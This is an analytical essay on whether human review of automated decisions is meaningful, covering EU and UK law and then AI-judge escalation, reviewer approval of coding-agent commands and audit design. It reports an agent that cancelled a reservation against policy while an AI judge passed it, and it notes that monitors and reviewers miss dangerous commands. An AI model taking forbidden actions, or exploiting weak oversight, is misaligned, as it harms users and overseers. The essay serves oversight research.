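Suppose a resolver settles disagreements between human raters and a scoring program on a school-leaving exam. The resolver sees the machine's score, has 30 seconds per essay, and sides with the machine 97% of the time. In the EU and the UK, whether this counts as human review affects which rules the exam board must follow and what rights its students have. The laws mostly require a person who can change the result, and offer much less guidance on how to tell whether that person is actually judging the essays.

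### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organizations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. When organizations rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view, and contest the decision.

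*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European data protection authorities, in guidelines adopted in 2017, wanted human involvement to be more than "a token review". Article 22 therefore still applies if the reviewer simply approves whatever the machine produces. Otherwise, an organization could pay someone to click "approve" and claim that its decisions were not based "solely" on automated processing.

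The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applied the same rules at the time. In a 2019 post, the ICO said the rules required reviewers to weigh up the machine's recommendation and have the "authority and competence" to go against it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) quotes a further warning that the law may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. A high rate of agreement is therefore a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't prove a violation.

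The best-known recent penalty is the fine of almost €825 million that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems had automatically deactivated drivers whom they flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Because the authority found that the decisions were fully automated, it didn't have to distinguish real review from token review, so the case doesn't settle how good a review has to be. Uber has appealed.

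### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a case closer to the resolver's situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A woman could not get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but refused to reveal which elements it had used or their weights. It argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

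The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score is too low. The CJEU held that if a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by calling its score mere preparation for the bank's decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it.

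The judgment focuses on how much the machine's answer determines the result, and a person's presence at the end does not settle that. But the court set no percentage threshold, and its reasoning relied on one company producing the score and another using it. An exam board that buys scores from an outside company might be in a similar position. If the board runs the program itself, the older question of whether the resolver's involvement is meaningful probably matters more.

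### The UK's version

The UK now has a different rule under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate a person. A minister can also declare by regulation that certain kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful, so the resolver's legal status could change even if the work stays the same.

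Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions, which took effect on February 5, 2026, replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system. An organization can usually make significant decisions by machine if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

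The same law has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A resolver who could overrule the machine but never did would satisfy this test. "Meaningful" involvement must therefore require more than an opportunity to intervene.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March 2026, suggests what that is. A reviewer should:

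- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision before it takes effect, and expects organizations to record how the reviewer was involved. Its consultation on the draft closed in May. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organizations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

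None of the five criteria requires blind review. The ICO says occasional spot checks are not enough, because decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. It also lists awarding grades among decisions that may be significant. If UK law applied in Texas, the 72% of written answers that no person scored in spring 2024 could therefore count as solely automated decisions, despite the state's large random sample. A GRE essay scored under the check-score rule would probably not count as one, because a rater reads it even when no resolver does.

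This approach makes sense for protecting individuals, since an audit of other students' essays doesn't help a student whose own essay was scored wrongly. But a hurried review of every case may count as human involvement even if it reveals almost nothing, while a random audit, which can expose shared errors, doesn't count as involvement in the decisions it leaves out.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

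Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as amended, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system and to "remain aware" of automation bias.

A company could meet this part of Article 14 by keeping resolvers aware of automation bias, and they might still follow the machine. In earlier experiments, warnings and training did little to improve people's use of a machine's answers. Article 26 separately requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

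The Act's strictest review requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for a person, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two verifications disproportionate. Doing so removes the protection in some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

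Two verifications may also protect less than they seem to. Both people check a match that the machine has proposed, so both could anchor on it, and two similar faces could mislead the machine and both people. Article 14 requires the verifications to be separate, but it doesn't expressly require either person to pick the face from a set of candidates without knowing the machine's choice. It also doesn't require anyone to look for matches that the machine missed.

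### Which scoring programs are covered, and when

Article 14 does not yet apply. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

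Annex III includes AI systems for evaluating learning outcomes. An exam board can't avoid the rules just by adding a resolver. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change.

It is less clear how the Act would classify a check score. In its education examples, the European Commission treats a system that proposes exam grades as high-risk. It exempts a tool that flags unusual patterns in a teacher's grading for another person to investigate, because the tool is not meant to replace or influence the teacher's assessment. A check score partly resembles both. It never enters the student's result, but the program scores every essay, and that score determines whether a second person's judgment will change the result. The exemption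 also doesn't cover systems that profile people, and evaluating someone's writing might count as profiling.

### Complaints and exam marking

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to decide users' complaints about moderation under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The article doesn't specify how closely staff must look at each complaint, so a platform might argue that software can draft every answer as long as a qualified employee supervises the process. The rule covers only complaints, so it doesn't require a person to review the original removal.

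In a 2024 policy paper, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, said that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work, because its rules require human judgment in marking. It also cited the risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. A check score seems to fit this position, since only human scores count in the result. A contributory score is harder to classify, because a person also marks the work but the machine supplies part of the mark.

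### The resolver with thirty seconds

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of compliance tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The resolver would do well on most checklists. The table's rows on platforms and biometrics describe hypothetical cases with the same working conditions.

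| Rule | Position on paper | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Satisfied if the resolver has the authority and competence to overrule the machine | Reasons for individual decisions, including agreements, and proof that resolvers suffer no penalty for overruling |
| SCHUFA judgment | Doubtful, because the machine's answer nearly always prevails | How often the result would change if the resolver saw a different machine score |
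| UK law and the ICO's draft | Satisfied if a trained resolver decides before results come out | Records of what the resolver considered, and proof that 30 seconds is enough |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Satisfied if resolvers can override the machine and know about automation bias | How many deliberately planted machine errors they catch |
| AI Act, biometric matches | Not satisfied by one resolver, unless the two-person rule is waived | With two people, whether each reaches a verdict without seeing the other's |
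| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Satisfied if qualified staff supervise the complaints | How often they correct wrong decisions in a sample with reliable answers |
| Ofqual's position | Satisfied, because AI is not the sole marker | How the resolver's marks compare with blind marks for the same essays |

The 97% figure can't settle the matter unless we also know how accurate the machine is on disputed cases. Suppose the disputes are about whether an essay passes, and the machine is as accurate as the first rater. The machine is then right in 50 of every 100 disputes, so a resolver who sides with it in 97 must be wrong in at least 47. The resolver could be right every time only if the machine were right in 97 of the 100. For that to happen when the first rater is wrong on 10% of all essays and the two make unrelated errors, the machine could be wrong on only about 0.3% of all essays.

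The overall agreement rate can also hide a difference between passes and fails. Suppose the machine's score would fail the student in half of the disputes. A resolver could agree with the machine in all of those, overrule it in 6% of the rest, and still agree with it 97% of the time. The review would then never help a student with a failing machine score. In the SCHUFA case, the finding about "almost all cases" likewise concerned people with low scores.

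The 30-second limit is easier to assess. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the resolver can read 120 words in that time, which is enough for most social media comments but only a fraction of most exam essays. If the ICO expects a reviewer to consider the relevant data, and that data is the essay, the exam board would have trouble showing that its resolver had done so.

### Green's objection to oversight requirements

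In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that human oversight requirements can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they expect people to recognize and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do. The requirements make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

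The exam board could use its resolver in this way. If critics showed that the program underrated certain students, the board could answer that a person has the final say, instead of fixing or abandoning the program. A student who then got a wrong result could blame the resolver, who had 30 seconds to decide and no control over the program. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights describes a related problem, in which technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organizations that use their systems.

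Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would need to be able to review and approve these justifications before the agency adopted the algorithm.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad for some kinds of review. Radiologists in the German screening study read each mammogram before the software could alert them, and the alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. So people can sometimes make good use of a disagreement with a machine. But results vary so much between designs that a legal requirement for "human oversight" can't guarantee any particular result, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

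The best reply to Green is that catching errors is only one purpose of review. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) identifies several claims about how oversight contributes to fairness, including that it creates accountability by giving responsibility to people. A program can't owe a student an explanation or answer for a mistake. Review also gives students a way to get wrong results corrected. In Dallas, seven students passed their English exam after rescoring, which mattered to them whether or not rescoring made the state's scores more accurate on average.

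This is a good argument for a right to challenge a decision, but it does little to defend the resolver. The student never learns of the dispute and has no chance to present an argument. If the same resolver also handled appeals in 30 seconds each, the student could appeal but would rarely get a correction. Accountability also requires someone with the power to fix the program, such as the official who chose it.

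Under Green's proposal, a government could demand evidence that oversight works before adopting a scoring program and still let every student contest a score afterwards. He objects when a government offers the right to contest a score in place of that evidence.

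## Designing AI oversight that escalates to people

AI developers also need the kind of evidence Green asks for, because they increasingly use one AI model to judge another's output. The judge might decide which of two answers is better, or whether an AI agent followed a company's rules. People can't check every verdict, so the judge typically settles the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. Some designs also send people the cases where several judges disagree.

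### How an AI judge passes on a case

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation with JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible answer, but no explanation. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise GPT-6, a stronger and far more expensive model, judges the case without access to JEV's verdict. A person could take GPT-6's place.

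Judges sometimes favor whichever answer comes first, so JEV judges each pair of answers in both orders and the system averages the probabilities. Suppose JEV gives answer A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first and 75% when A comes second. The average is 85%, which is below a threshold of 90%, so the pair goes to GPT-6.

| Pairs of answers | Sent to GPT-6 | JEV alone | JEV with escalation | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
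|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ordinary questions (1,340) | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| Hard questions (270) | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| Live test on new questions (570) | 74% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

The first two rows use a 90% threshold, which the researchers fixed in advance. For the live test, they chose thresholds of 95% and 99% using 100 labeled pairs from each of two new sets of questions. On the ordinary questions, the combination beat GPT-6 because JEV was right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong.

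If people replaced GPT-6, they would have to review between 2,500 and 7,400 of every 10,000 pairs. The number depends on the questions, so a developer can't plan its staffing from someone else's results.

How a developer chooses the threshold also affects the risk of losing accuracy. Li and colleagues looked for the cheapest threshold that kept accuracy within two percentage points of GPT-6's. When they chose it using the average result from about 100 labeled cases, it had roughly a 45% chance of losing more than two points on new cases. Requiring even a pessimistic estimate to stay within two points cut that risk to about 5%, but sent more cases to GPT-6.

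A confidence threshold does little to catch errors that the judge makes with high confidence. Among pairs of answers on which JEV was at least 90% confident, it was wrong on 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborately written, but on 7.9% when the worse answer was. When JEV judged whether general responses contained made-up claims, with no reference text to check them against, its average confidence was 91%, but it matched the human labels only 53.5% of the time.

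### What a guarantee of human agreement covers

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a statistical guarantee for this kind of system. The developer chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the method finds a confidence threshold that should meet it. The guarantee has the form

P(judge agrees with people | judge's confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 90%

The method uses a set of cases labeled by people, 500 in the main experiments. It starts with the strictest threshold and gradually loosens it, checking how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases it would settle. It stops before the true disagreement rate could plausibly exceed 10%, even if the observed rate is lower. For example, if the judge would settle 100 of the labeled cases, at most five can be disagreements. Six would be too many because a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would have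 six or fewer disagreements about 12% of the time, and the method allows only a 10% risk of choosing a threshold that misses the target.

The researchers measure the judge's confidence by having it imitate several annotators, each based on a few examples of human preferences, and checking how far the imitations agree. If a small, cheap model isn't confident enough, a larger one tries. If the largest isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict, and a person could step in.

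The system settled 55.7% of cases when the target was 90% agreement on which of two summaries was better. It met that target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's answer whenever its reported confidence was 90% settled 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of splits.

The guarantee is useful, but it is weaker than "90% accurate" suggests. It applies to the average over all the cases the judge settles, so agreement could be much lower on some types of case. It also covers only agreement with people, which is the right goal if the question is which summary people prefer. But if the question is whether a proof is valid, a judge that has learned people's mistakes can meet the target by repeating them.

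The labeled cases must also resemble the new ones. Jung and colleagues found that the guarantee still held when the judge compared answers from AI models missing from the labeled set, but a change in the kind of question could be harder to handle.

The cases the system leaves to people are also the ones they disagree on most. In one dataset, an average of 90% of annotators shared the majority view on the cases the system settled, compared with 82% on those it declined. One person's answer may therefore be just another opinion, so the developer might need several people to review each of these cases.

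### When people settle disagreements about AI output

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examines a case where a judge's consistency is misleading. On the tau2-bench benchmark, AI agents handled 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer. In one, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent canceled it anyway, the exchange ended politely, and an AI judge passed the conversation.

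The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the conversations, so escalating its inconsistent verdicts would have sent only about 2% of the conversations to people. But its verdicts matched the benchmark's scoring, which checks the final state of the database, only 56.2% of the time.

To find out which verdicts were right, two annotators labeled 120 conversations without seeing any automated verdict. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and made the right choice about whether to change the database. They confirmed 11 forbidden changes. The judge had passed all of them, but a simple rule that compared whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred caught them all.

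Escalating every disagreement between the rule and the judge would have sent all 11 forbidden changes to a person, but it would have meant reviewing about 22% of all conversations. This suggests a crude check that uses different information can be a better second judge than another run of the same model. But someone has to specify in advance which requests call for a change, and the rule can't be used to check whether a permitted change was the right one.

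The annotators disagreed with each other on at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations, though the sample deliberately included cases on which the automated methods disagreed. On policy compliance, they discussed the criteria and judged again, but still agreed only 74% of the time. They then settled the disagreements in a meeting and wrote down their reasons. Withholding the machines' verdicts kept those verdicts from influencing the labels, but the two annotators, one of whom was Im, could still persuade each other.

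*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) shows more clearly how one resolver can change measured agreement. Parikh studied how 60 language models respond when a user pushes them to endorse a false claim or a bad plan. Three people, including Parikh, labeled 50 conversations, marking, for example, whether the model had warned the user or acknowledged their feelings. Their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Parikh then ruled on the marks where people and AI labelers differed, accepting 113 and rejecting 73, and agreement among the three sets of human labels rose to 0.79.

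The same person had corrected all three sets of labels using the same rules, and Parikh acknowledges that this largely explains the increase in agreement. The three people had not come to see the conversations in the same way. At least three of the six AI labelers had proposed 112 of the 113 accepted marks, so the close match between the machines and the corrected labels is partly circular.

The rulings may still have been right. Parikh's labels also moved closer to those of a second person who had never seen the machines' marks, and their agreement on whether the model had given a warning rose from 0.26 to 0.80. A program could test its resolvers similarly by having two of them rule separately on some of the same disputes.

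Sometimes another machine resolves the disagreement between machine and human scores. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 proofs and passed a proof only if all three did. This combined verdict differed from the human grader's on 121 proofs. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of them without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the human grader on 22 and with the three models' combined verdict on 18.

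The sample included a larger share of the proofs that the models passed and the human failed. After adjusting for this, the human prevails in about 52% of the disputes, close to an even split. Changing the human grades wherever GPT-5.5 disagreed would raise the models' apparent accuracy from 87.9% to about 94%, without anyone rechecking the 879 proofs on which the models and the human agreed. Grayzel doesn't make this change, which would repeat the mistake of discrepant analysis.

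Some of the disputes came from the grading scale. People graded from 0 to 7, with 6 as the pass mark, but the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that the models passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5, which the models could not give. Other disputes were about conventions, such as whether a contestant can cite a classical theorem without proving it. Someone with authority over the competition has to decide what the rule is, so a more capable grader can't settle these disputes.

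Li and colleagues' check of their benchmark shows why it helps to review more than the cases on which judges disagree with each other. In a 990-case subset, one team member reviewed every case where JEV or GPT-6 disagreed with the benchmark's label, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. In 26 of the cases from a set of factual questions, the two judges agreed with each other but not with the benchmark. The evidence did not support the benchmark's label in 24 of them. A review limited to disagreements between JEV and GPT-6 would have missed these faulty labels.

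### Showing reviewers evidence instead of a verdict

When a case reaches a person, the machine may still be able to help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested ways of doing this for fact-checking. An AI system and online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the workers' majority vote.

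On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers were 71.3% accurate, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using their answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed different groups of workers different parts of the AI's output for the low-confidence sentences.

| What workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
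|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

The full output helped most when the AI was right, but it misled workers when the AI was wrong, so it brought no clear overall gain. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, had no clear effect in either case.

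When workers given evidence handled the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since workers from earlier rounds could return. In a later round, routing low-confidence sentences to more practiced workers gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without any assistance. By then evidence no longer helped, and showing workers the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A developer would therefore need to retest its reviewers' tools as the reviewers improve.

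The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences. Even in the best version, about 125 of those errors, calculated from the published rates, were in the high-confidence group that no person checked.

Assistance can also make people worse at catching the errors that matter most. When Shi and colleagues asked people to judge detailed plans by AI agents, unaided groups recognized 89.7% of the unsafe ones. That fell to 81.2% among people who saw a model's candidate answers, and to 84.9% among those who worked through subtasks that a model had mostly filled in. Both kinds of assistance made people better at recognizing safe plans.

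### Approving an agent's requests

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but they may do so because they prefer another approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

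Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
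|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. If a perfect resolver had instead settled every disagreement, 110 dangerous commands would still have gone through.

Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, and real users might be more careful. The test also doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe commands. Still, the testers' catch rate is so low that routine approval looks like a very weak safeguard.

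Anthropic made the classifier the default for many users in August 2026. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving requests by hand. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### How many agreed cases to audit

A random audit can estimate how many errors remain among the cases that nobody escalated. Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen cases on which machine and human agreed, and finds no errors. If a share p of all agreed cases were wrong, the chance of this result would be

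(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Higher error rates would make a clean audit even less likely, so an auditor who finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For clean audits of other sizes, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Agreed cases audited | Upper limit with no errors found | With one error | With two errors |
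|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

An error rate just under 1% may still be too high, since it would mean almost 10,000 errors among a million agreed cases. The limit also applies only to the whole group from which the auditor drew the sample. A company that wants the same assurance for each of 20 languages needs 300 cases in each, or 6,000 in total, which is why a random sample as large as Texas's is useful.

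The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If the auditor catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes roughly

upper limit ÷ s

If an auditor who catches half of all errors finds none, the audit shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. If the auditor catches 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, it shows only that the rate is below about 7%. A clean audit by people who approve nearly everything is therefore very weak evidence that the error rate is low.

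### Design choices and their costs

Each of the following measures addresses a different weakness in human review.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blind first judgment | Anchoring on the machine's answer | A full human reading without the machine's help |
| Hiding which opinion is the machine's | Trusting or dismissing an opinion because of its source | Reviewers can't use what they know about the machine's typical mistakes |
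| Random audit of agreed cases | Shared errors | Many readings that find nothing |
| Planted cases with known answers | Reviewers who stop reading or always defer | Realistic cases are hard to write |
| Limits on queue length | Fatigue and rushed decisions | Delays or more staff |
| Tracking whether overrules were right | Reviewers who overrule correct verdicts | Long follow-up and reliable outcomes |

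Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's verdict is probably the best default when they can do the task well alone, although the experiments on remedies support it only partly. If the task requires a lot of research, reviewers could see the evidence first and the verdict only after they have answered. Hiding whether a verdict came from a person or an AI is easier, but the AI's writing style may reveal it.

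These measures all take time from the same reviewers. Suppose a team can do 1,000 careful readings a week, and the system escalates 800 cases. The team could use 150 of the remaining 200 readings for an audit of agreed cases and 50 for planted cases. In two weeks, the audit would cover 300 cases.

If escalations rise to 1,400, it would be safer to reserve the 200 readings for the audit and let some escalated cases wait, even though the team will be tempted to drop the audit because nobody is waiting for its results. A sudden rise in escalations may mean that the incoming cases have changed, which is when the team most needs to know whether the judge's confident verdicts are still reliable. An agent's command should not run while its request waits for review. If the system instead approves requests the team can't reach, those requests get no human check.

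The planted cases also help interpret the audit. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 80%, although with so few cases it could plausibly be from 66% to 90%. At 80%, an audit of 300 cases that finds no errors puts the error rate below about 1.2%, instead of the 1% it would be if reviewers caught every error. To apply this catch rate to the audit, some planted cases must look like ordinary agreements in which both judges are wrong, and reviewers must not be able to tell them from real ones.

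Checking whether overrules were right takes longer. Researchers in London needed to follow women for 39 months to learn that arbitrators had overruled the AI system on 93 cancers. If a reviewer approves a harmful command from an AI agent, the damage may be visible, but a harmless command that the reviewer blocks never runs, so nobody learns that blocking it was a mistake. To find these mistakes, a developer could run a random sample of blocked commands in an isolated copy of the system. The developer should also record whether reviewers were right when they agreed with the machine, since a reviewer who rarely overrules it can be right every time they do and still miss most of its errors.

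### When the machine is better than the reviewer

Escalating uncertain cases improves accuracy only if people do better than the machine on those cases. The fact-checkers did, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people did worse than the machine on a harder mix of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority vote of online workers on 49.9%. On the questions where the model was least confident, which were also harder for people, the workers were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%.

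People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of all the questions. By the same figures, the model was right and people were wrong on about 28%, so when only one side was right, it was the people about a quarter of the time. Choosing between the two answers by confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the model alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and types of assistance. Even the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

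These were online workers, and specialists would probably do better. But a developer shouldn't assume that a person improves the result just because the machine is unsure. The developer can check by comparing the person's answers with the machine's on a sample of escalated cases with reliable answers.

Showing weaker reviewers the machine's suggestions can make the problem harder to see, because their accuracy can rise while they get hardly any better at catching the machine's errors. When the workers saw the model's two most likely answers to its low-confidence questions, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own. Xu and colleagues found that most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, the improvement was small and could be due to chance.

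One response is to ask people questions they can still answer. A reviewer who can't assess an agent's whole plan may be able to tell whether the customer authorized a refund. Im's simple rule took the same approach, checking one fact about each conversation rather than how well the agent handled the rest. People can also set the standard, as with the rule on citing theorems, even if a machine applies it more accurately than they could.

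Breaking a problem into smaller questions doesn't always work, though. Xu and colleagues had the model divide its low-confidence questions into subtasks and asked people to answer the parts it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 10 points on one set of factual questions and by 25 points on questions about long texts, but it didn't rise on three tests of whether someone was being deceptive. The researchers suspect the subtasks asked what the conversation was about instead of helping people judge whether the AI was acting deceptively.
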